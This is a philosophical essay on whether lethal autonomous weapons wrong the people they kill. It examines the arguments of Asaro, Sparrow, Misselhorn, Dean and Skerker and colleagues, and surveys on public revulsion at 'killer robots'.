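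Consideration still matters when the law permits killing. A soldier may legally kill the conscript asleep in his barracks, but she still has to decide whether to do it, and Asaro thinks that under the laws of war she should use compassion as well as classification. A machine could have a rule to spare sleeping soldiers, but then a programmer would have shown the mercy in advance, without any particular soldier in mind.

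Unlike Nagel, Asaro does not require the decision-maker to express any attitude to the victim, or the victim to be able to recognise one. A calm officer who studies a file, thinks seriously about the man in it and orders a strike has given him consideration. Asaro's model for a legitimate killing is something like a well-run court, whereas Nagel used "bureaucratic" as a term of criticism. Asaro's version is easier to turn into law, because a treaty can more easily require a procedure than an attitude.

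Another problem is that Asaro's argument relies heavily on the word "arbitrary", which has two senses. In one sense, a killing is arbitrary if there is no good reason for it, so a machine that attacked only lawful targets would kill less arbitrarily than a panicking soldier. Heyns (2017), a South African human rights lawyer, uses this sense when he writes that machines that cannot target properly would kill arbitrarily and violate the right to life. In the other sense, which Asaro needs, a killing is arbitrary if nobody considered the reasons for it. Sharkey explains that Heyns also thinks targeting without human deliberation would be arbitrary, even if machines performed as well as humans.

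Is an unconsidered killing wrong even when there are good reasons for it? A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin clearly wrongs him. But an accurate weapon is not much like a coin, because it selects people by the features that make them lawful targets. A closer comparison is a judge who signs whatever verdict a very reliable lie detector produces, without opening the file. Many people would think the defendant had a complaint even if he was guilty, though they would probably be less sure than in the case of the coin.

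### Asaro's later versions

In 2012 Asaro wanted governments to establish the duty as an international norm by writing it into a treaty. By 2016 he thought a norm was already forming. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, quotes Asaro's statement in "Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause" that there is "already an emerging norm concerning meaningful human control" over targeting and violent force. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly through the diplomatic talks after 2014. Asaro had used similar words in 2012, when he wrote that a human needs to be meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force.

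The Martens Clause gave Asaro's argument a new legal basis. The clause first appeared in the preamble to one of the Hague Conventions of 1899 (ICRC 2017), and later treaties repeat it with small changes. The 1977 version, which Human Rights Watch quotes, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. An opponent of autonomous weapons who relies on the clause does not have to show that the rules of distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement. The clause also explicitly protects combatants, which helps with the case of the soldier in the desert.

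Asaro thinks opinion polls may help show what public conscience dictates but cannot settle it, because conscience involves a sense of duty and not just a preference. This seems right, since people might dislike a weapon merely because it is new. It also means that the clause cannot replace his 2012 argument, which tried to explain why people have a duty to decide on killing for themselves. He still needs such an explanation to show that conscience forbids machines to make that decision.

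Governments have agreed to something weaker than the norm he describes. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, note that in 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but that the consensus went no further. A government could accept this principle and still say that the officer who launched the weapon is responsible for everything it does. Crootof points out that a state might even regard the original programming as enough human control.

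Asaro has also written and spoken about autonomous weapons as part of the wider ethics of AI. The New School's *SMS Faculty Member Peter Asaro Publishes a Chapter* announced his chapter in the 2020 Oxford volume *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* describes a conference talk in which he discussed who should be liable for the harm these weapons do, since they are not legal or moral agents. This point supports his claim that nobody can hand an obligation to a machine. However, a commander can be liable for a death without ever having considered the person who died.

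### Soldiers get no hearing

The parallel with courts looks weak in battle. A soldier under attack hears no charge against him and has no chance to reply or appeal. His enemies do not have to show that he has done anything except belong to an army. If combatants had the rights of defendants, almost every killing in war would violate due process, whether a rifleman or a machine carried it out.

Asaro needs a more modest parallel. When a police officer shoots a man who is about to kill a hostage, the man gets no hearing either. But the officer has to judge that shooting is necessary, and an inquiry can question her afterwards. An essay in Defense One (2015), adapted from testimony to the United Nations talks, suggests that the right to life works similarly in war. It cannot protect soldiers from being killed as such, but it can still protect them from being killed arbitrarily or unaccountably.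 This fits well with Asaro's description of due process as a right to have deliberation "made publicly accountable", which requires that someone has deliberated even if there is no hearing.

He can also explain why deliberation has to come before the killing. A speed camera can issue a fine without a person looking at the photograph, and drivers tolerate this because they can later contest the fine before a person. Nobody can correct a mistaken killing, so a right to review afterwards would do very little for the victim. This is a good reason to have a strong safeguard beforehand. A defender of autonomous weapons will say that a sufficiently accurate machine is the strongest safeguard available, and the analogy with the speed camera does not refute that.

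Asaro's argument also faces a legal difficulty. He can appeal to both human rights law and the laws of war, which Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treats as the two principal legal regimes that regulate armed conflict. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that in war, the laws of war determine what counts as an arbitrary killing. An attack that complies with distinction and the other rules is therefore hard to call arbitrary in law. So Asaro has to find a requirement of deliberation in the laws of war rather than simply import it from the courtroom, and in the laws of war it may be only an assumption that humans would do the fighting.

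### Artillery and "each and every case"

Asaro's duty has to require more than a human decision to deploy the weapon, because somebody always makes that decision, even when the weapon is autonomous. But it can't require somebody to consider each person who dies. An artillery officer who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, so that requirement would forbid the shelling, along with most of what armies do to one another.

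Asaro's wording allows one decision to cover several lives, as long as a human makes it for each attack. At one point he calls for an informed and considered decision "regarding those lives in each and every use of force". He criticises carpet bombing for the civilians it kills, and does not suggest that it fails to consider each enemy soldier. The committee he had helped to found took a similar position in 2014. According to Crootof, it listed minimum conditions for meaningful human control, including awareness of the target area, time to deliberate on the nature of the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. An artillery officer with a good observer could meet these conditions, although she could not call back a shell in flight.

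This permits artillery but forbids a more selective weapon, which seems odd. Suppose she could lawfully shell the trench, but instead sends in a machine that attacks only the people it identifies as soldiers. The machine might spare a medic whom a shell would have killed.

Asaro's best answer is that the two weapons usually require different things of the officer. Before she fires a shell, she has to satisfy herself that an attack on everyone in the trench is justified, despite the harm to any civilians, because the shell will not distinguish between the people there. An officer who sends a machine can skip this step and rely on the machine to work out who may be killed, but Asaro's duty forbids that reliance. If she has already made the judgement for everyone there, and uses the machine only as an extra precaution, she has not delegated the judgement. But Asaro would then have to allow some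 uses of weapons that are autonomous by his definition.

### Judging a class of targets in advance

An officer might also try to judge people by description. She could decide that any armed man in enemy uniform who crosses a certain ridge tonight is a lawful target, and leave the machine to find such men. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes attacks of this general kind. Sensors collect data, and software compares the data with target profiles that people encoded beforehand. The people who plan the attack do not specify when and where the weapon will use force.

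Asaro's comparison with courts is more helpful here than it was with hearings. A legislature that passes a law against murder has made a considered judgement about murderers, but it has not convicted anyone. A court still has to decide whether a particular defendant committed murder, and may find circumstances that the legislators never imagined. An officer who approves a target profile is like the legislature. The men who cross the ridge may be deserters, or may be carrying a wounded friend and have no intention of fighting. Someone has to decide whether the profile still justifies attacking these men. Asaro thinks this always takes interpretation, since international law has rules but is not like chess.

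The reply is weaker where there is little left to interpret. A torpedo that attacks any vessel with the sound of a particular class of enemy warship, in waters where no other ships sail, may leave no doubtful cases, and the warship has perhaps two hundred people on board. Asaro accepts that a treaty might have to exempt borderline systems such as missile defences, but those mostly destroy objects. He could say that a person should still decide whether to sink this ship, since it might be heading home with its guns destroyed. That is a reason to want a human decision, but his argument leaves open whether the crew could claim one as a right if the captain who fired the torpedo would have sunk the ship anyway.

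## Sparrow's argument that the relationship is missing

Asaro's argument left open whether a warship's crew could claim a right to a human decision if the captain who fired on them would have chosen to sink them anyway. Sparrow tries to explain what such a crew would be missing. In "Robots and Respect" he first concedes much to people who think autonomous weapons could be accurate, then asks why the weapons should still seem disturbing.

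### Where the machines might work

Sparrow thinks machines could tell targets apart in some restricted settings, mostly outside cities, because fighters in cities mix with civilians. Submarines, for example, rarely carry civilians. Tanks and self-propelled guns have outlines, radar returns and heat signatures unlike those of cars and lorries, and he thought in 2016 that existing systems could reliably tell them apart. A commander could also confine the weapon to a "kill box", a marked-off area in which she is satisfied that destroying any military object would be justified. The machine would then not have to weigh military advantage, because she would have done so beforehand.

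Recognizing crews who can no longer fight remains a problem. A ship may have lost its guns, or be leaking so badly that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, and still look like a working warship on radar. Some have proposed that forces carry beacons to signal surrender. Sparrow finds this more practical for ships and vehicles than for people, and a beacon doesn't protect a wounded man who never got the chance to surrender. But he concludes that if the risk of attacking such people by mistake is low enough, worries about hitting the wrong targets are unlikely to rule the weapons out.

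Arkin has suggested that a human could monitor the robot's moral reasoning and step in when it goes wrong, and others would have the robot call for help in hard cases. Sparrow replies that relying on human help would give up much of the weapons' military advantage. He adds that recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as resolving it, so a robot that cannot recognise that a man is surrendering will also fail to identify the situation as one that requires help.

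Arkin also holds that robots need only do better than human soldiers, whose record in Iraq he shows to be poor. Sparrow thinks the right standard is arguably perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. We can demand perfection of soldiers because they can always hold their fire. Sparrow says that if we know a machine will sometimes break the rules, only someone who cares about nothing except the number of dead civilians could defend sending it. This conclusion seems hasty, because a commander who sends human soldiers can also predict that some will break the rules, and she usually has to send somebody.

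Sparrow thinks it also doesn't help if the civilians prefer robots. Brian Williams, who wrote a book on the CIA's drone campaign, argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow accepts that such a preference may be rational. But he does not count it as meaningful consent, because these people have to choose between two armed threats and may have done nothing to bring on either. Without consent, the only remaining argument for drones is that they do less harm.

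### A question nobody asks

Sparrow therefore needs an objection that would still apply to a machine that hits only lawful targets, and he looks for one in Nagel's idea that soldiers must maintain an interpersonal relationship with the people they attack. He adds an account of how the rules of war help them do this. A soldier who asks whether she may shoot a man accepts that he might have a right not to be attacked. In Sparrow's view, she acknowledges his humanity by asking, even if he turns out to be a combatant and she may shoot. He thinks she also acknowledges the humanity of bystanders when she weighs their deaths against the value of the target, as she must.

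This would explain how a machine could wrong the conscript asleep in his barracks. He has lost his protection from attack, but the question still arises about him. When an autonomous weapon attacks him, the software may classify him correctly, but no person has asked that question. Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies, and that the absence of a human intention appears profoundly disrespectful.

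However, the absence of a relationship cannot be disrespectful in itself. A landslide that kills a hiker has no relationship with him, and it doesn't insult him. An absence is disrespectful only if somebody ought to have been there, as when a man skips his brother's funeral. With an autonomous weapon, that person is presumably the officer who launched it. But once we take her into account, it is less obvious that the relationship is missing.

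### Killer or tool

Sparrow sees this difficulty and presents it as a choice between two descriptions of the robot. People who say that nobody decides are treating the robot as the killer. If the robot is the killer, the relationship is absent, because respect is a relation between moral agents and the robot is not one. But if it is not a moral agent, it seems odd to say that it does the killing. We could just as well call it a tool that one person uses to kill another. The relationship would then hold between the officer who authorises the launch and the people she intends to kill.

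The officer who launches the weapon does not know whom it will kill, and there may not yet be any fact about who that will be. Sparrow does not think this rules out a relationship of respect. Much the same is true of cruise missiles and mines, and although many people feel uneasy about killing strangers from far away, those who think about the rules of war have not decisively rejected every weapon that does it.

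Sparrow finds it awkward to call an autonomous weapon a mere tool. Its advocates praise it for making complex decisions without a human operator, and the more they do so, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the commander's intention. Even if it is not a full moral agent, it may be an "artificial agent" with enough agency, or a good enough imitation of agency, to interfere with the relationship between the killer and the people killed. Sparrow argued in 2007 that such weapons can leave nobody responsible for a death. He now adds that when this happens, it is not plausible that the commander is acknowledging the humanity of the people her machine kills.

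Sparrow does not base his case on this, because it seems to require a more demanding idea of autonomy than his own definition does. Some weapons in development probably have no agency, and he accepts that these transmit their users' intentions.

In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, the German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2024) rejects the choice between killer and tool and argues that some machines belong to a category of their own. Her simplest example is a chess program, which takes in the position of the pieces, works out which moves are legal and picks the most promising one. Its programmers did not pick that move, and could not have, since the program plays far better than they do. She therefore calls the program an agent, though not a moral one. A machine that could recognise the morally relevant features of a situation and apply the right norm would be a moral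 agent in a limited, functional sense. It would still lack consciousness, intentionality and free will, so nobody could hold it responsible. She regards agency without responsibility as the central feature of AI systems.

If Misselhorn is right, the victim of an autonomous weapon may be doubly disadvantaged, because the machine is enough of an agent to come between him and the officer but not enough of one to respect him itself.

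An unpredictable machine probably does not come between people in every way that matters, though. Suppose a man cheats at correspondence chess by copying a program's moves. He did not think of the moves and may not even understand them, but he has still beaten his opponent on purpose and has to answer for it. His opponent could fairly complain, however, that the two of them never really played each other. Using a machine therefore seems more likely to prevent a relationship between two people than to remove responsibility for the result. This gives Sparrow some support, but a chess game is supposed to be an encounter between two minds, and he and his opponents disagree about whether a battle is supposed to be anything like that.

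Misselhorn adds that whether a machine counts as a functional moral agent depends partly on human purposes and interpretations. She imagines a chatbot that detects when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humans died out while it was still running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. If the same is true of weapons, whether a robot is a killer or a tool depends partly on how people regard it, so inspecting its software more closely will not settle the question. Sparrow's next argument also depends on how people regard the robot.

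### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow thinks that even if the robot is a tool and the officer has a relationship to the people it kills, the relationship may be of the wrong kind. In Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016), he says that at one extreme there may be no relationship at all, but with more realistic weapons there is "a relationship of disrespect rather than respect".

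Sparrow starts from Nagel's concession about convention and applies it to respect in general. Our duty to respect our enemies' humanity does not depend on convention, but what counts as respecting them depends partly on what people in a given society take acts to mean. If most people think that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for the value of his life, then it does, and an army that does this treats its enemies with contempt even if it kills only lawful targets.

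Sparrow's main comparison is with the treatment of corpses. Almost everyone regards mutilating dead enemies as a war crime, although the dead cannot suffer. Sparrow says it is wrong because of what it expresses about the dead. What counts as mutilation is partly conventional and can change, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much less open to revision. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead fathers and Callatians who ate theirs, and each people was appalled by the other's custom.

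In the manuscript of the article, but not in the main text of the published version, Sparrow writes that exposing people to being killed by a robot means treating them "like vermin". He doesn't develop the comparison, but presumably he is thinking of how a householder who sets rat traps doesn't care which rats the traps catch and isn't trying to communicate anything to them.

Sparrow also uses this argument to answer a technical objection. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a piloted helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. They treat the aircraft as only a platform and conclude that nothing can be wrong with the weapon in itself. Sparrow replies that this is inconsistent. To show that the officer has a relationship with the dead, the defenders treat the autonomous system as her means of killing.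 They must then also treat it as her means of killing when others ask whether the means is acceptable, so the means to be judged is the robot she sent, not the missile it fired.

The comparison with corpses is open to question. A soldier who cuts the ears off a dead man usually does it to degrade him, and it gains his army nothing. An officer may send an autonomous weapon because she expects it to spare civilians, without feeling contempt for anyone. Sparrow can answer that a gesture's public meaning does not depend on private motives. Someone who makes an obscene gesture in a foreign country has only made a mistake if he doesn't know what it means, but if he does know, he cannot complain when people take offence. If people see killing by robot as contemptuous, officers presumably know this.

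Another problem is harder to answer. Sparrow believes that the popular fear of "killer robots" comes largely from the thought that nobody decides who dies. But he has just said that this thought treats the robot as the killer, which he finds problematic. So the public's revulsion, on which the fallback relies, may rest on a confused picture of what the robot is. That alone would not defeat the fallback. Some customs about corpses may have begun with mistaken beliefs about ghosts, and breaking them would still be disrespectful. But Sparrow can't assume that the revulsion would persist once he has corrected the public's picture.

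### Calling the weapons evil in themselves

Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are mala in se, "evils in themselves". The just war tradition uses the phrase for means of war that nobody should ever use, however useful or carefully aimed they are. In the interview he gives poison gas, fragmenting bullets and rape as the traditional examples, and admits that it is hard to say what unites them. For autonomous weapons, he thinks the evil lies in what their use expresses. He is therefore unpersuaded by critics who want to see how the weapons perform before anyone bans them, because he objects to using them at all, whatever their effects.

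Sparrow finds it somewhat unsettling to class a weapon as evil in itself by treaty, since people ought to be able to see that a thing is evil in itself without consulting the law. He replies that people have always argued about what belongs in this category. Armies once regarded some weapons as legitimate that people now think evil in themselves, and it took a period of moral argument to change people's view of chemical weapons. If the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, he expects people to say that the treaty recognised a truth that was already there.

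This is consistent, because a weapon can have a social meaning before there is any law about it. But "evil in itself" still sounds stronger than the argument allows. Poison gas burns the lungs whatever anybody thinks of it, whereas on this argument using an autonomous weapon expresses contempt only as long as enough people see it that way. It is also unclear how many kinds of autonomous weapon people see that way. When they hear "killer robot", they think of something like a machine that hunts men through a village. They may feel differently about a torpedo that hunts submarines, even though submarines have people in them. Sparrow thinks underwater combat is one of the settings where autonomous weapons would best distinguish legitimate targets from others. If people are not revolted by such torpedoes, their revulsion at other autonomous weapons does not support a ban that includes torpedoes.

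### What people think of killer robots

The fallback needs evidence about what people think, and in 2016 Sparrow cited one opinion survey, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter ran in the United States in 2013. She asked about robotic weapons that can independently decide what to target and when to fire. Dean (2022) reports in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* that 39 per cent strongly opposed using them and 16 per cent somewhat opposed it, a majority of 55 per cent. But Sparrow also needs it to be true that they opposed the weapons because they saw them as disrespectful. Dean points out that people might have objected because they thought the technology was unreliable, were pacifists, or disliked giving rich countries a further advantage over poor ones.

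A later poll gives a better idea of people's reasons. Ipsos polled people in a number of countries for Human Rights Watch and published the results in February 2021. About 61 per cent opposed the weapons. When asked why, 66 per cent of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean calculates that this is roughly 40 per cent of everyone polled, and he calls it weak evidence of widespread revulsion. Among the opponents, 53 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent worried about technical malfunctions. Some clearly had several reasons, and a poll like this can't show which they would have kept if engineers had dealt with the others.

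An experiment can get closer to this by fixing the expected results and changing only who makes the decision. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports one that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran in June 2022 with 999 American adults, recruited online with quotas for gender and party. Each participant read about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander has found a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

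The researchers gave one group no information about errors, and 7 per cent of that group chose the autonomous drone. They told another group that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. This doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone, so about 13 per cent chose it. Some people had therefore objected only because they assumed the machine would make more mistakes, but roughly seven in eight still wanted a human to choose the target when the risk was the same.

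This is the best evidence for Sparrow in any of these surveys, but it has limits. Participants had to pick one drone, so someone with a mild preference for the human pilot counts the same as someone who found the autonomous drone revolting. The researchers also equalised only the risk to civilians, so participants could still suppose that the autonomous drone was more likely to fail in its mission. In a separate survey, people who thought an autonomous drone less effective were less likely to choose it.

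The preference for a human pilot also weakened quickly when it meant more risk to civilians. In a group told that the human-operated drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were ten times as high as in the group with equal risks, which implies that about 60 per cent chose it. In another group, told that the human-operated drone was much more likely to hit civilians, support for the autonomous drone was hardly any higher, and perhaps a third of participants still preferred the human pilot. Some of them may have disbelieved the figures, but a minority of Americans do seem to hold something like Nagel's absolutism about machines.

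Adding a statement that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In the separate survey of 1,037 people, most thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for deaths that an autonomous drone caused, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. This result fits the idea that wanting a human to decide is a different concern from wanting somebody to blame.

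A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would be a worse violation of a prisoner's dignity. People who scored high on these questions had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But this concern for dignity mattered less in the groups where the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes.

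The results of the separate survey are more awkward for Sparrow. The researchers asked people to compare death by the two kinds of drone, and 71 per cent saw no difference in human dignity. Yet 41 per cent thought it less ethical for the computer program to do the killing. Some participants in the main experiment made similar comments, for example that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that humans have compassion and computers don't. None of the comments the researchers examined clearly linked this to dignity.

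Sparrow could say that ordinary people do not use "dignity" as philosophers do, and that those who want human hands and human compassion are describing respect in other words. He could also say that people may find both drones undignified, since the question only asked for a comparison. But if they do, remotely piloted weapons are also wrong by their shared understandings, and the argument no longer distinguishes autonomous ones. A case Sparrow mentions in the interview may be an example of this. In 2016, American police killed a man with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot, which caused public unease. Sparrow grants that the robot was not autonomous. A human had decided to kill the man, so the people who were disturbed may have been reacting to the robot itself.

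*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the largest recent study. For it, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention. The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

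These figures do not prove that people have grown more tolerant since 2013, because the questions differ. The 2026 survey item describes a defensive system, and people who would accept a machine that stops an attack might not accept one that seeks out victims. The item also refers to destroying "enemy units", which could mean tanks. An average near the middle can also result from a sharp division between people who are appalled and people who approve. Even so, the scores for appropriateness would probably be lower if people generally understood the use of such weapons as an outrage. It is hard to imagine most countries giving the mutilation of corpses a middling score.

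Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by asking how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly rated the fully autonomous system lower, so the principle does influence their view of the weapon. But a general belief that AI benefits society predicted the ratings about four times as strongly. People who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more favourable to the weapon. The researchers suggest that some of them may think their country needs it because others will have it.

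Another difficulty is whose opinion should count. This matters more to Sparrow than to an ordinary campaigner, because Nagel says that the victim should be able to recognise the attitude an attack expresses. If contempt depends on shared meaning, the attacker and the victim presumably have to share that meaning. The Americans in the drone experiment were imagining an attack on a village in Nigeria, and their answers don't show what the villagers would take it to mean. The nine-country survey also left out people in active war zones, including Ukraine, as the researchers acknowledge. People who live under attack may feel more strongly about machines than people who live in safety, or they may no longer care how the explosives are delivered.

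### How much revulsion should count

For the sake of argument, Dean grants Sparrow's premise that revulsion is widespread. He thinks such revulsion would give us some reason not to use autonomous weapons, but a fairly weak one.

Dean first accepts that a convention can matter without being well founded. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves had replied to Sparrow that public attitudes should count only if they have sound moral reasons behind them. Dean sees the appeal of this. If an enemy asked us to send only white soldiers, on the grounds that only white people were worthy opponents, we should ignore the request. But he then imagines an enemy whose religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul and who asks us not to use ammunition that contains it. If other ammunition worked just as well, he thinks it would be disrespectful to refuse, even though we consider the belief a superstition.

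Dean then distinguishes the basic respect for persons, which Kant and his followers treat as the foundation of many or all of our duties, from the symbolic respect we show by following conventions. We may owe people symbolic respect because we owe them basic respect, but it does not carry the same weight. In a society where touching strangers with the left hand is rude, you should avoid it, but not if you need both hands to drag a stranger out of a burning car. Likewise, an army may break a convention against copper bullets if using them would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Dean claims only that conventions are often outweighed by things like saving lives, and that revulsion at autonomous weapons does not obviously outweigh saving lives or defending people against unjust attack.

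Dean slightly misreads Sparrow. He often writes as if using the weapons disrespects the people who feel the revulsion, by implying that their feelings don't matter. Sparrow is worried about disrespect towards the people the weapons are used against. If you spit in a man's face, you wrong him because of what spitting means, not because you have ignored society's opinion about spitting. Insulting the person you are killing seems more serious than slighting the feelings of the public at home.

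But Dean's main point still holds after the correction. Suppose soldiers could stop a bomb from going off in a crowded market only by cutting the hand from a dead enemy and pressing it to a fingerprint lock. This would normally be the kind of mutilation that Sparrow condemns, but most people would think the soldiers should do it, with regret. If saving enough lives can justify mutilating a corpse, then the comparison with corpses supports a strong presumption against autonomous weapons but not an absolute prohibition. Sparrow might reply that the need changes what the act expresses, since the soldiers cut off the hand to save people and not to degrade the dead man. But an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to save civilians could say the same.

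### If attitudes change

Artillery and submarines horrified people at first, but people got used to them. In a note to the article, Sparrow accepts that if the same happens with autonomous weapons, the argument from disrespect will eventually lapse. He suspects that it won't happen, because people who live among robots will have psychological and social reasons to insist on the difference between "us" and "them". In the interview he is less sure. He says that sending robots to kill might come to seem normal, or soldiers might come to believe that a good warrior refuses to do it, as many already believe that a good warrior refuses to rape. He thinks the question is open now and that people who want a ban should try to fix the present understanding in place.

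There is little sign yet of such a code among soldiers. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members have doubts about fighting alongside AI in a major war, but their trust depends on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. Their doubts are mostly about whether the equipment works. Rosendorf and his colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that the public would support autonomous weapons if these turned out to be better than human operators at telling insurgents from civilians. They warn that a ban might then be hard to sustain.

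A government that wanted to use the weapons could therefore use them anyway, wait until the public stopped being shocked, and then truthfully say that using them no longer expressed contempt. The first soldiers killed this way would have been wronged, but soldiers killed in the same way twenty years later would not. Sparrow could accept this, since the meaning of other gestures changes too, but he cannot easily explain why anyone should try to stop the change. If the duty of respect is permanent and only the ways of showing it vary, then a society that comes to see robots as an ordinary means of war has lost nothing and has only changed its customs, as people do when they start cremating their dead instead of burying them.

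Sparrow has a reason to resist the change only if revulsion is more than a custom. In the interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he says that public outrage is one indicator that something is wrong with the relationship between the killer and the dead. In the article, by contrast, he claims that the shared attitude helps to make the killing disrespectful. If outrage is only an indicator, the wrong could outlast it, just as slavery was wrong when most people accepted it. But then somebody has to say what the outrage indicates. Sparrow's answer would have to be a broken relationship between the officer and the person she kills, and he was unable to show that this relationship is broken when the robot is only a tool.

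## Other accounts of why the killer must be a person

Sparrow concluded that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though still strong enough to support a ban. Other philosophers have looked for a firmer basis, arguing that soldiers never gave machines permission to kill them, that a machine kills for no reason, that killing in war has to be reciprocal, or that a killer must be able to hold fire or to feel what he is doing. Some doubt that their arguments would justify a ban.

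### The martial contract

Soldiers can usually kill enemy soldiers without wronging them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) try to explain why, and argue that the explanation does not extend to machines. They suppose a "martial contract" between the soldiers of opposing armies, in which each soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by the other side and in return may attack them.

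Skerker and colleagues derive this contract, which nobody actually signs, from a duty to support just institutions. People have this duty even toward foreign institutions, because just institutions protect other people's rights. For example, a tourist has to obey a foreign police officer who is doing her job properly, and the officer does not wrong him by giving him orders. If everyone insisted on their usual rights against the police, the police could not protect anybody. Similarly, armies could not defend their countries if every soldier kept his right not to be attacked. So we can treat soldiers as if they had given up that right, even if they never thought about it.

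Soldiers do not give up their right to life altogether, because then anyone could kill them without wronging them. An enemy still wrongs a soldier by killing him wantonly or with needless suffering. An ordinary civilian also wrongs a soldier by shooting him while the soldier is obeying the rules of war. It therefore matters whom the soldier has permitted to kill him.

Skerker and colleagues argue that only someone who can have duties can hold a permission, because the holder must be able to judge when not to use it. A landlord may be entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent but decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. To make this kind of judgement about killing, a person has to grasp how much the target's life matters to the target. People learn this from knowing that they themselves will die and from caring about projects that may fail. An engineer can program a machine not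 to shoot the wounded, but the machine cannot understand that this rule differs in kind from a rule about matching shirts and ties. Even a sociopath is closer to understanding in this respect than a machine is, because he values his own life.

If a soldier cannot give a machine permission to kill him, an officer who has that permission cannot pass it on to a machine. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who sends a machine therefore does something the enemy soldiers never permitted and violates their right not to be attacked. Skerker and colleagues say that a wounded volunteer cannot rationally resent the enemy soldier who shot him, but can rationally resent an officer who sent a robot to shoot him.

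This account has an advantage over Sparrow's because it does not depend on what the public thinks sending a robot expresses. It also explains why long-range weapons are acceptable. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he, rather than the missile, chooses the target, and he can understand what he is doing.

This account also raises the question of whether the robot is a killer or a tool. The accountant may not send the papers to another firm, but he may run them through software that flags suspicious payments, and the client does not need to give the software any rights. Skerker and colleagues accept that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is likewise only the means by which an officer kills. But a highly sophisticated one could be better than a soldier at telling a gun from a camera and at reacting in time, and still understand nothing about morality. They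 think such a machine does enough to count as the one that targets people, but cannot hold a permission to do so.

Oddly, this means that improving a weapon can make it violate the contract. A crude machine that attacks anything warm in a certain valley would be a tool, so using it may break the rule of distinction but would not breach the contract just because it is a machine. Using a machine that carefully picks out the combatants in the valley would breach the contract and wrong each of them.

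Suppose a police officer releases a dog into a dark warehouse to catch a burglar. The dog decides whom to seize, and nobody has ceded any rights to a dog. If the arrest is otherwise proper, few people would say that the officer wronged the burglar by delegating the arrest to a dog. Skerker and colleagues think that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. They could reply that killing is much more serious than an arrest, but the seriousness of an act does not usually change who is doing it.

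### Who is bound by the contract

Skerker and colleagues leave conscripts aside and say that a more complex argument would cover them. This is a serious omission, because many soldiers in large wars are conscripts. If soldiers enter the contract by volunteering, the conscript asleep in his barracks never entered it, and a human enemy who kills him wrongs him, as a machine would. The obvious remedy is to rely on the duty to support just institutions, which applies to conscripts too. But a defender of autonomous weapons can then reply that if machines let a foreign army protect its people with fewer deaths on both sides, this duty might include letting that army use them.

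Some soldiers might also prefer to face robots. A robot doesn't torture prisoners or take revenge for dead friends, and a well-designed one would reliably accept surrender. This preference ought to matter, since the contract depends on what soldiers can reasonably be supposed to accept, and partly on what benefits them. Skerker and colleagues would answer that people cannot cede a right to a machine, whatever they prefer. But soldiers could instead permit enemy officers to use robots against them, just as a patient can permit a surgeon to have a robot make the incisions.

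It would not necessarily make a difference if both armies used the weapons, since two armies that poison each other's wells both do wrong. But poisoning wells leaves the soldiers on both sides worse off. Skerker and colleagues say that the rules of the contract balance military success against the enemy's suffering. If both armies used accurate machines for years and fewer soldiers died as a result, it would seem more natural to say that they had changed the contract's terms than that they were both breaking it. If the machines fought only each other, there would be nobody for them to wrong.

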